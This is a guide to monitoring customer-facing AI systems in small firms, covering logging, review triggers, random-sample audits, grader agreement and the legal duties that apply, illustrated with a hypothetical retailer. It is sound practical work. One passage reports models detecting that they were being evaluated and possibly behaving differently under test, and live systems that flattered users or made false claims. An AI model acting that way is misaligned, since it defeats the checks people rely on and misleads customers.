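# Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Small Firms: Output Auditing, Human Review Triggers and Drift Detection

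## Why a live AI system needs watching, and what a small firm can spare for it

Monitoring an AI system means measuring how it behaves once it is in use. Software firms monitored their programs before modern AI, but a system that writes text or reads documents can go wrong without crashing or showing an error message. It is largely up to the deployer, the firm that uses the system, to notice these failures, rather than the vendor that built the model. A large deployer can assign engineers to this work, but a small one usually rents its model, has no AI safety staff, and can spare only a few staff hours a week.

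A hypothetical 12-person online retailer uses an AI system to draft 2,000 replies a month to customer emails about parcels, returns and products. Each draft is an output, meaning anything the system produces that someone may act on. Other examples are an extracted figure, a score or a decision. A draft goes to the customer unless someone holds it back.

Of the 2,000 drafts, 80 are wrong, which is an error rate of 4% before any person has reviewed them. The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong under a written definition of error. The retailer counts a draft as wrong if it misstates a fact about the order, the product or the shop's terms, promises something the shop does not offer, or leaves the customer's question unanswered. It does not count clumsy sentences. If it did, the error rate for the same drafts might well be 10%.

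To apply the definition, someone needs to know the ground truth, which is the correct answer for a case as established by a competent person or by what later happened. When a customer asks whether she can return a jacket after 20 days, an employee can find the ground truth by looking up the order and the returns policy. When the draft promises a parcel for Thursday, the firm learns the ground truth by seeing whether the parcel arrives that day.

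Each wrong reply that goes out costs the shop 60 euros on average in refunds, repeat deliveries and lost custom, so 80 of them cost 4,800 euros a month. Reviewing one draft takes four minutes and costs 3 euros in wages. Reviewing all 2,000 would take about 133 hours and cost 6,000 euros, which is more than the errors cost. The shop has only six staff hours a week for monitoring, and nobody there knows that the error rate is 4%.

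### What a test before launch leaves open

A careful owner would try the system before letting it answer customers, perhaps on 50 old emails. If the true error rate is 4%, the chance that all 50 drafts come out right is 0.96 to the power of 50, or about 13%. Roughly one such test in eight would therefore show no errors in a system that goes on to produce 80 wrong drafts a month. A bigger test would help, but the greater difficulty is probably that a test of any size measures the system only on the emails, instructions and model of one particular week.

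Real inputs differ from test inputs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its first argument for monitoring. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the study in March as NIST AI 800-4, and it is the main official survey of the subject used here. According to the study, evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The retailer's 50 old emails, for example, date from spring. In autumn, customers ask about a product the shop did not sell in spring, put two questions in one message, or write in Dutch. People may also write differently once they suspect that a machine is answering, and participants in the NIST workshops said that nobody yet documents this kind of change in users well.

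The same email sent twice can also produce two different replies, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Rao and colleagues note that the difference may be subtle or vast. A test that runs each email once therefore checks only one of the many replies the system could give. Suppose the system answers a certain returns question correctly 90% of the time. It will probably pass a single test, but if 50 customers a month ask that question, about five will get a wrong answer.

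The system now in use may also differ from the one that passed the test. The vendor can replace the model, or an employee can edit the prompt, the standing instructions the shop sends with each email. Replies can also become wrong without any change to the software, for example if the shop shortens its returns period and forgets to update the prompt. Such changes over time, whether in the inputs, the outputs or the error rate, are called drift.

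Rao and colleagues also report that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently under test. This seems a small worry for a shop that tests with its own old emails, since these look just like live ones. The evidence that live systems can fail, even after testing, is solid. Rao and colleagues cite published cases of live systems that invented facts, flattered users or made false claims, some of them after rigorous testing. But they give no general figure for how far accuracy falls between test and use, so a firm has to measure that for itself.

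### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring work into six categories. The right-hand column below applies each of them to the retailer.

| Category | Question in NIST AI 800-4 | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | How many drafts are wrong, and is the number rising? |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | How often is the drafting tool slow or down? |
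| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Do employees who review drafts notice the wrong ones? |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a hostile email trick the system into revealing another customer's address? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does the shop handle personal data in the emails lawfully? |
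| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do automated replies wear down customers' trust in online shops? |

Functionality is the main subject here. The other categories are covered where they relate to it, especially human factors, because a review step protects customers only if the reviewer catches errors. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap.

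The categories come from a study by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 members of an AI consortium. (Rao and colleagues put total attendance at over 250, although these figures add up to 216.) The staff expanded the literature to 87 papers using participants' suggestions and the reference lists of papers they already had. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and excerpts from the papers were added to the same scheme. The study organizes what experts find difficult but does not measure how common each difficulty is. Its attendance figures distinguish academics, evaluators and deployers, but not large firms from small ones.

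Still, the difficulties of cost and expertise apply closely to small firms. Participants spoke of the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring" and said that organizations may skip it for that reason, and that keeping a human in the loop adds to the cost. Firms also struggle to hire qualified people or train the ones they have, and one participant warned that a lack of experts leads to "blind spots and overconfidence". Overconfidence may be the worse of the two, since a firm that knows it has a blind spot can at least assign someone to check it.

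Money alone does not always fix the shortage of ground truth. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that correct labels for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable. Without them, an evaluator has no reliable way to tell whether an output is right. The retailer is fairly lucky, because the order system or the returns policy answers most of its questions. A firm that uses AI to sort job applications is in a much worse position, because it may never learn how the people it turned away would have done.

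The workshops also left open basic questions that participants raised: how often to monitor, how large a deviation should prompt action, and what to do after finding an anomaly. NIST's summary of the study, *New Report*, lists the right monitoring frequency and the balance between automated and human checks among the open questions. It does not give small firms an agreed procedure to copy.

### How small firms use AI

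Official figures suggest most small firms do not yet use AI, or do not think of themselves as using it. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), fewer than 20% of American firms with four or fewer employees reported using AI in the data to May 2026, compared with 37% of firms with at least 250. In retail the share was about 14%. Between December and May, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. The question covered AI use in any business function during the previous two weeks.

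Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021 (The Brussels Times, *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*). Across OECD member countries, most of them wealthy, 11.9% of small firms and 40% of large ones use AI, according to the OECD's *AI Adoption by Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025).

Surveys of workers give much higher numbers. For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's Main Street AI Monitor (2026), Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of 1,070 people employed at American businesses with 2 to 499 staff. Half used AI at work. The share was 43% at businesses with two to nine employees and 59% at those with 100 to 249. The Foundation describes these last two figures as shares of businesses, but they are better read as shares of workers because the survey sampled workers.

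The two sets of numbers conflict less than they appear to. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compared three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI in some form. Allen attributes much of the gap to whether a survey counts firms or people, since most American firms are tiny but most employees work at larger ones. Employees also sometimes use AI without the firm having decided to adopt it. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on the national Census data, shows 17.9% of firms using AI in a business function and 22.6% with employees who use it for work tasks.

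Vendors' surveys show even higher adoption and deserve more caution. Intuit, which sells accounting software, reported that 88% of small British firms use AI regularly, according to TechRadar's *UK SMBs are now using more AI than their American counterparts* (2026). Goldman Sachs, a bank, produced the 86% adoption rate in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) by surveying graduates of its own small-business training programme, who are hardly typical owners.

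For monitoring, how firms use AI matters more than how many use it. Among the AI users in the Chamber Foundation's sample, 64% mainly used it for personal productivity, such as drafting and summarizing, and only 6% used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at the firm level. Of the AI-using firms, 66% said that it only augments tasks, and 57% used it in three business functions or fewer. About 117,000 businesses answered, but they were only around 10% of those asked. In most small firms, then, a person probably sees the output before it has any effect. The retailer has gone further than most, but it uses AI for a common purpose, customer service, which 39% of firms mentioned in Intuit's vendor survey.

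Formal checking looks rare. Goldman Sachs found that about 74% of the AI-using owners in its sample had no formal policy on employees' use of AI. Pax8, a marketplace that sells AI and cloud services, asked small and medium-sized businesses about AI tools they had built themselves. *SMBs Are Building AI, But Lacking Governance* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 36% had a formal review and 41% a consistent but undocumented one, though it is unclear which group of firms these percentages describe. In the same survey, 35% of firms already engaged with AI had found unapproved AI running in the business within six months. Neither survey measured how often the systems were wrong.

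### What a small firm lacks, and what it has

Small firms usually use AI models that another company controls. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports figures from the Goldman Sachs survey in which 86% of AI-using owners relied on standalone chatbots and 12% on custom-built tools, though these shares may describe rural owners only. A firm that uses a vendor's model cannot inspect its internals and may have little say over when the vendor changes it, so the firm has to monitor the model through its inputs and outputs.

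Low volume makes those observations harder to interpret. The small shop produces 80 wrong drafts a month, while a retailer with two million replies a month and the same error rate would produce 80,000, enough to show a change within a day. If a product line accounts for 5% of the shop's email, it yields 100 drafts a month and about four errors, so a move from three errors to six could easily be chance. The shop also starts without labelled data, meaning stored cases with their correct answers attached, so someone has to make each label by hand.

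The person who monitors the system has other work. Business2Community's *Small Business Owners Are Using AI to Manage Multiple Companies, Survey Finds* describes a vendor survey of 1,000 American owners, paid for by Adobe. The average owner filled five roles a day, and 54% acted as customer service representative. At the retailer, the employee who monitors the system also answers the difficult emails. Her six hours are most at risk in December, when draft volume is highest.

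Some parts of monitoring are easier in a small firm, however. The people who check the drafts know the products, the terms and many of the customers, so they can often work out the right answer in minutes, where a large firm would need written guidelines and hired graders. They can also read a larger share of the output. Six hours a week is 26 hours a month, enough to check 390 drafts at four minutes each, or nearly 20% of the system's output. The same hours would cover about 0.02% of the large retailer's two million. Participants in the NIST workshops asked who can act on a problem once somebody finds it. In a firm of 12, the person who finds a wrong draft can often correct the prompt the same afternoon, provided the shop has kept the draft and the email it answered.

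## What to record, and what the law asks of a firm that uses AI

To trace a wrong reply back to its cause, the retailer needs a log, a file where the software adds an entry for every draft. The log has to include drafts that nobody reviewed or complained about, because the retailer cannot work out an error rate from complaints alone.

### One entry, field by field

Suppose the shop cut its returns period from 30 days to 14 on 1 September. On 12 October a customer asks about a jacket that arrived 20 days earlier, and the system wrongly tells her that she can return it. The table shows the complete entry a week later. In the table, a confidence score is a number meant to show how likely an output is to be correct, and a review trigger is a rule that sends an output to a person before it takes effect.

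| Field | The retailer's entry | What the field makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and order number | Entry 10-0764, order 58213 | Linking the draft to the order and to any complaint |
| Time | 12 October 2026, 09:14 | Counting errors by week and comparing them with known changes |
| Input | "My jacket came on 22 September. Can I still send it back?" | Finding the ground truth, and running the same email again later |
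| Retrieved documents | Returns policy, version of 3 March; order record | Telling an outdated source from a misread one |
| Model and prompt version | Vendor's model of 2 September; shop's prompt no. 7 | Comparing drafts from before and after a change |
| Output | "Yes, you have 30 days from delivery to return it." | Measuring the error rate before review |
| Confidence score | 0.93 | Checking whether high scores go with correct drafts |
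| Review trigger | Order above 100 euros | Counting how many drafts each rule holds back, and how many of those are wrong |
| Reviewer's action | Employee B approved it unchanged after 35 seconds | Seeing whether review stops errors |
| Final text | Same as output | Knowing what the shop promised |
| Later complaint or correction | 19 October: warehouse refused the jacket, customer complained, shop paid the refund. Cause: old policy file | Learning of errors that the reviewer missed |

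The field for retrieved documents saves the most work here. It shows the employee that the system read the March policy correctly and that nobody had replaced the file. Without this field, the shop would know only that the draft was wrong, and someone might spend an afternoon rewriting the prompt. The employee can also search for every other entry since 1 September that used the same file. If 50 customers a month ask how long they have to return something, about 80 will have received the old answer by 19 October.

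Software has to fill in nearly all of these fields. At two minutes per entry, an employee would need 67 hours a month to log 2,000 drafts, and she has 26 for all monitoring. She can fill in the last field by hand, since 30 complaints a month would take her about an hour. Storage costs almost nothing, because at five kilobytes of text per entry, a month's log is ten megabytes. The shop can record just the version of each retrieved document, provided it keeps one copy of every version. If the vendor supplies no confidence score, that field stays empty.

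To keep the log trustworthy, employees add corrections to an entry and never overwrite the original draft. The software also logs drafts that someone deleted or that came out blank, since these are failures too. A system that takes actions, such as issuing refunds, also needs a record of each action.

### When the vendor holds the records

A firm that buys a helpdesk or recruitment program with built-in AI may see little more than the finished text. Rao and colleagues, in the NIST study, list logging across distributed infrastructure among the difficulties of monitoring. Even a 12-person shop has a version of this problem, because its emails are in the helpdesk program, its orders are in the shop software, and the documents the AI retrieved may be only on the vendor's servers.

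The employee starts with the program's export function. She exports one week of records, compares the number of rows with the number of replies sent that week, and checks which fields the export contains and how far back it goes. This takes about an hour and helps the firm find any gaps before a dispute arises.

If there is no usable export, the shop can send a copy of every outgoing reply to an archive mailbox. Each copy preserves the time, the final text and usually the customer's email quoted underneath, but not the draft, so nobody can tell afterwards whether an employee corrected it. These copies therefore show only the error rate after review, which can stay low while the drafts get worse. To measure the rate before review, employees can save the original draft for a random selection of emails before editing. At two minutes each, 50 drafts a month take less than two hours.

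The shop also needs a dated list of changes, which can be a shared document. Someone adds a line whenever an employee edits the prompt or replaces a policy file, or the vendor announces an update. Saving a copy of the program's settings once a month helps to date the changes that nobody wrote down.

The rest depends on the contract. A small customer can rarely negotiate a vendor's standard terms, but it can compare vendors before it signs. The Australian Government's *Statement 38*, though written as a set of monitoring criteria for public agencies, is a useful source of questions. It counts the user's prompts, any of the organization's own data added to them, and the generated content as data to protect. Agencies have to make sure that the supplier does not use their data to improve its products, that only authorized people review the data, and that an authorized user can delete all of it.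 A small deployer would also want to be able to export its logs in a readable format, and would want the vendor to keep them for a stated period and announce model changes in advance.

### Customers' data in the log

A detailed log also contains customers' names, addresses and problems. Some emails include details the shop never asked for, such as an illness that explains a late return. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a firm to have a stated purpose and a legal basis for keeping personal data, to collect no more than is necessary for that purpose, and to delete the data when the purpose ends. Monitoring gives the firm a reason to keep more, because nobody knows in advance which detail will explain the next error.

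The right-hand column of the table above partly addresses this conflict by giving a purpose for each field. If the shop has not used a field for that purpose in a year, it should probably stop collecting it. The remaining risk depends on how the shop masks the data, who can access it and how long the shop keeps it.

Masking means replacing personal details with placeholders such as "[name]" before storage. Simple search rules can find email addresses, phone numbers and bank account numbers because these follow fixed patterns. Names and street addresses don't, but the shop can take them from the order record and search each email for them. These searches will still miss some personal details in free text, such as a neighbour's name or a diagnosis, so someone should read 50 masked entries and count the details that remain. Masked entries that keep the order number are still personal data, since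 the shop can look up whose order it was.

Masking can hide errors, too. If the system sends one customer's address to another, an entry that reads "[address]" in both places looks normal. The retailer might therefore keep full entries for six months, open only to the two employees who check drafts, and masked entries for 13 months, so that it can compare one December with the next. If a customer has a dispute with the shop, it would keep the full entry longer. Monthly totals, such as the number of drafts and errors, don't identify anyone, so the shop can keep them for as long as it likes. These periods are suggestions for this shop, and the GDPR does not set a number of months.

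Customers have a right to ask for a copy of their data, and in many cases for its deletion, so the shop must be able to search the log by person. The log also records how fast and how well employee B reviews drafts. This is personal data too, and the shop should tell its staff what it records and whether it will use the figures to judge them.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns an error much like the one about the jacket. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on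 the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week of the first booking, but did not get it.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. This required showing that the airline owed the customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that the customer lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The link to the correct page did not help Air Canada, because the airline could not explain why customers should have to check one part of the site against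 another.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in fees. (The two tickets in the decision add up to 1,640.36 dollars, but the tribunal worked from a total of 1,630.36, so the damages seem to be ten dollars too low.)

Air Canada brought very little evidence. The screenshot of the chatbot's answer came from Moffatt, the customer, and the airline gave no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. It relied on its contract terms without supplying a copy. It also did not show what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of about 380 dollars per flight and inferred that the airline had no better one. Moffatt had also phoned an Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking, and neither side had evidence that the employee said anything about applying after travel.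 A note of that call might have mattered a lot, because a customer can hardly claim to have relied on a chatbot's answer after an employee has corrected it.

Air Canada would probably still have lost the case with a complete log, since one of its representatives had already admitted in an email that the chatbot used "misleading words". But the log could have shown how many other customers had received the same answer, and a routine check of the chatbot's answers against the policy page could have found the contradiction before anyone made a claim.

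Barry Sookman's legal commentary *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on the liability of people who use pre-programmed tools. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind higher courts or courts in Europe. Still, its reasoning depends on ordinary ideas about a business's responsibility for its statements rather than on anything specific to AI, and the retailer would be unwise to rely on "the system wrote it" as a defence.

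### The EU AI Act: which uses are high-risk

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and a firm's duties under it depend on what the firm uses AI for. Short of a ban, its strictest rules apply to uses it calls high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples a small firm could come across, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's creditworthiness. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* adds the pricing of life and health insurance. Annex III of the Act lists these uses. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

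Replies about parcels and returns are not on the list, so the retailer's drafting system is almost certainly not high-risk. If the shop also buys a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, that program probably is high-risk, even though the owner decides whom to interview. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that under the Commission's draft a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that this is because human involvement does not change the system's purpose or the area in which a firm uses it.

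The exception covers systems that do not materially influence the outcome. ADVANT Nctm's article *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* mentions tools that only classify documents or reorganize information, without assessing the particular case. A program that puts applications in folders by job title might qualify. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate them. It is hard to see how a program could rank applicants without doing that.

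### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 sets out the duties of a firm that uses a high-risk system. The full text, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is short enough for an owner to read in ten minutes. For the shop with its ranking program, the main duties are these:

- It follows the vendor's instructions for use. Where it controls the data that goes in, it makes sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the purpose.
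- It assigns oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.
- It monitors the system on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it informs the vendor or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stops using the system. It reports a serious incident immediately, to the vendor first.
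- It keeps the automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.
- It tells applicants that it uses the system to help decide about them. If it uses such a system on its own staff, it tells them and their representatives beforehand.

The duty to stop means that someone has to be able to sort the applications by hand that week. Because of the words "to the extent" in the retention rule, a shop whose vendor keeps the logs and offers no export may not be breaking that rule, but it will have little to show an applicant who complains or an authority that asks.

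*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that firms point to an organizational chart as if it proved human oversight. Better evidence is a named reviewer with the power to decide, a stated trigger for stepping in, a route for passing problems on, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Firms also tend to have a retention policy but no proof that it covers the AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. In a small firm, one page can hold the names and rules, and a trial retrieval twice a year would show whether staff can retrieve the logs.

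### What the 2026 amendments changed

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products under Annex I. Older guides still give the original date for most of these rules, 2 August 2026. The delay was partly because the technical standards for vendors were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one, on quality management.

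The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 26. Most of its relief for small firms, such as simpler technical documentation and lighter quality management, goes to firms that build high-risk systems, so it does little for a shop that rents one. But the Commission must pay particular attention to small firms' needs when it writes guidelines on applying the Act, and those guidelines must now cover Article 26. The staff training duty is also lighter. A firm must take measures to support its employees' understanding of AI, but does not have to guarantee that any of them reaches a particular level. This duty applies to every deployer, including the retailer that uses AI to draft emails.

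An exemption for older systems could matter more. For private firms, the European Union's amended text applies the high-risk rules to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment program first sold in 2026 could therefore stay outside Article 26 for years. But a firm that rents its software doesn't control the design and may not hear of a change, so the exemption is a weak reason to skip the work.

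To find out whether a ranking program treats some groups worse, the shop might need data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The amendments now let deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including anonymized or synthetic data, would not do. Deployers must record why they needed the data, restrict and document access to it, pass it to nobody else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The rule does not require firms to make such checks. For a shop with 20 applicants a month, the groups would usually be too small to reveal much, which makes it hard to argue that the data is strictly necessary.

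### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* explains that since 2 August 2026, the Act has required providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Tools that merely help an employee who delivers the final response are exempt. The retailer sends most customer service drafts without anyone reading them, so the exemption probably doesn't cover those replies. The duty falls on the vendor, but the retailer should ask how the notice appears in an email and make sure its own template doesn't remove it.

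Mondaq gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the Act caps the fine at the lower of the two. A shop with a turnover of two million euros could be fined at most 60,000 euros.

### Automated decisions in the GDPR, the UK and American states

Data protection law adds rules that do not depend on the AI Act's list. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a firm bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A reply about a late parcel hardly ever has such an effect,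 but automatically rejecting a job application very likely does.

Adding a token human review does not take a decision outside Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. For a firm that uses AI to sort applications, the log of the reviewer's actions is therefore also legal evidence. If it shows that the reviewer accepted all of the last 200 rankings in a few seconds each, the firm will struggle to argue that a person decided.

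The UK has loosened its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets firms make significant automated decisions on more legal grounds than the GDPR does, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The firm must still tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act describes a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so a British firm also needs a record of what its reviewers did.

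In the United States, the rules vary by state, and most of those that apply to small firms concern employment. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to have had them independently audited for bias within the previous year and to notify candidates. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and has required them to tell people when they use it for such decisions. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers with five or more employees to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, eight times the minimum in Article 26.

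Rules on decisions about consumers are less settled. California's privacy regulations require a business that uses automated technology for significant decisions, such as lending or housing, to notify people and, in many cases, let them opt out. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, and the regulations cover only those above certain thresholds of revenue or personal data, which a 12-person shop would usually not meet. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect, so a firm with customers or applicants there should check the law's current text and effective date before setting a retention period.

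## Checking a random sample of outputs by hand

The retailer's log does not show which drafts are wrong, and an employee has time to check only some of them. In an audit, she draws outputs at random, compares each one with the ground truth, and uses the share of errors among them to estimate the error rate for the whole month. The outputs she draws are the audit sample. The retailer audits 100 drafts a month at three minutes each, which takes five hours and costs 225 euros in wages. (Reviewing a draft before it goes out takes four minutes, because the reviewer may also have to rewrite it.)

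### Defining and grading errors

The retailer already has a definition of error, but it treats a forgotten side question the same as a leaked address. Translators have a system for telling such errors apart, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines the severity of an error by its effect on the usability of the text, from neutral to critical. The instructions for graders in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describe a minor error as style, grammar or word choice that could be better, and a major one as a serious change of meaning or a text that is difficult to read. The retailer does not count clumsy sentences at all, so it needs grades of its own, based on the consequences:

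| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No error | Correct and complete, even if clumsy | The draft gives the right delivery day in an awkward sentence |
| Minor | Wrong or incomplete, but a second email can fix it at little cost | The customer asks about size and colour, and the draft covers only size |
| Major | Costs the customer or the shop money | The draft accepts a return after 20 days when the limit is 14 |
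| Critical | Could injure someone or expose personal data | The draft contains another customer's address |

Each firm has to define "critical" for itself. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of translation grading, left out the "critical" grade because its definition often depends on context.

Some graders combine the severities into one score. *LQM* (2026), for example, uses 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. With these weights, 25 forgotten side questions count as much as one leaked address. The weights are also largely a convention, so it is better for the shop to count the errors at each severity separately.

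Borderline cases need a written ruling. For example, a draft might explain the returns procedure correctly but leave out that the customer pays the postage. The shop can choose whether to count the omission as an error, as long as it adds the case to its list of examples and follows the ruling from then on.

The checker also has to know where to find the correct information. *MisleadQA* (2026) describes an audit of test questions in which the checkers assumed that the source facts were correct and judged only whether each text followed the intended construction. At the retailer, the same assumption would hide the error about the jacket, because that draft accurately repeated an outdated returns policy. The checker should compare drafts with the current policy, regardless of which file the system retrieved.

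When the reviewer can't establish the right answer, she marks the draft "cannot tell". She then works out the error rate twice, counting these drafts once as right and once as wrong. With 4 errors and 3 unclear drafts in 100, the sample's error rate is between 4% and 7%.

### Drawing the sample

A spreadsheet is enough for the draw:

1. Export every entry for the month, including blank and deleted drafts.
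2. Put a random number next to each entry and save the numbers as fixed values, so that they don't change when the file is reopened.
3. Sort the entries by that number and take the first 100.
4. Save the list of entry numbers before anyone reads a draft.

The last step stops the checker from replacing a tedious draft with an easier one. *MisleadQA* likewise finalized its audit sample of 150 items before the checkers started, and selected the items without regard to known errors.

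She could also draw 5% of the drafts each week, about 25, which spreads the work into 75-minute sessions. But she should not take 100 drafts from a single Monday, because thirty of them might concern the same broken-down delivery van and would probably be right or wrong together. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations that the usual formulas give unreliable results for small samples with such clusters, even after the standard correction. Drawing individual drafts from the whole month avoids the problem.

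The shop can draw conclusions about the drafts nobody read because the checked ones were chosen at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what the checked outputs prove on their own from what random sampling adds. If the checker finds 4 errors in 100 of the month's 2,000 drafts, the other 1,900 could in principle all be right or all be wrong, so the month's total could be anywhere from 4 to 1,904 errors. Random sampling makes both extremes very unlikely. For example, a random sample would hardly ever contain 96 correct drafts if nearly all the month's drafts were wrong.

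### Grading without hints

The checker sees the customer's email, the order record, the current policy and the draft while she grades. She hides the columns with the confidence score, the reviewer's action and any complaint. A score of 0.93 could make her read less carefully, and a complaint could make her stricter with that draft than with the others. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) applied a similar rule to an audit of an automatic scorer. The graders, which were AI models, saw each response but not the scorer's label.

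After grading all 100 drafts, she opens the complaints column, since a complaint sometimes shows what actually happened, such as that a parcel did not arrive on Thursday. She records any grade she changes as a result. If possible, she should not grade drafts she approved herself. Two employees at the shop check drafts, so each can grade the drafts the other approved.

### Comparing two graders

A second person should grade some of the same drafts independently, to show whether the definition of error is clear enough for two people to apply it alike. In the retailer's first audit, both employees grade all 100 drafts, which takes another five hours. The table shows the result, with all grades of error counted as "wrong":

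| | B: right | B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right | 93 | 2 | 95 |
| A: wrong | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 96 drafts, which sounds excellent. But most drafts are right, so two people who each marked five drafts wrong at random would also agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

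By chance, both employees would mark 0.95 × 0.95 of the drafts "right" and 0.05 × 0.05 "wrong", for an expected agreement of 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value is middling because the employees agreed on only three of the seven drafts in the table that at least one of them marked wrong.

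Kappa depends heavily on how common errors are. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), two people sorted the behaviour of language models into eight categories. They agreed on 86.3% of cases, a lower share than at the retailer, but their kappa was 0.806 because having eight categories made them less likely to agree by chance. The two AI graders in Crayton's study agreed on 94 of 96 responses and had a kappa of 0.958, which implies a chance agreement of about 50%, compared with 90.5% at the retailer.

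Kappa is also unstable with so few errors. If the two employees had agreed on two wrong drafts instead of three, and each had still marked five wrong, kappa would have been 0.37. The shop should therefore look at the table and the disputed drafts before the coefficient. After the first audit, it can have the second employee regrade 20 drafts a month, which takes an hour. These will contain about one error on average, too few for a monthly kappa but enough to reveal some disagreements.

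To settle a disagreement, both employees reread the draft with the written definition. If they still disagree, the owner decides. They keep their original grades in the file and add the ruling to the list of examples. If a ruling changes the definition, they regrade similar drafts from earlier months. Otherwise the error rate could appear to rise only because the graders had become stricter. In the first audit, they conclude that one of the four disputed drafts is wrong. With the three they had both marked wrong, that makes 4 errors in 100.

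### What 4 errors in 100 mean

The sample's error rate happens to equal the true rate of 4%, but the shop doesn't know that. Another 100 drafts from the same month could easily have contained two errors or seven. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who called measuring and recording this kind of uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated".

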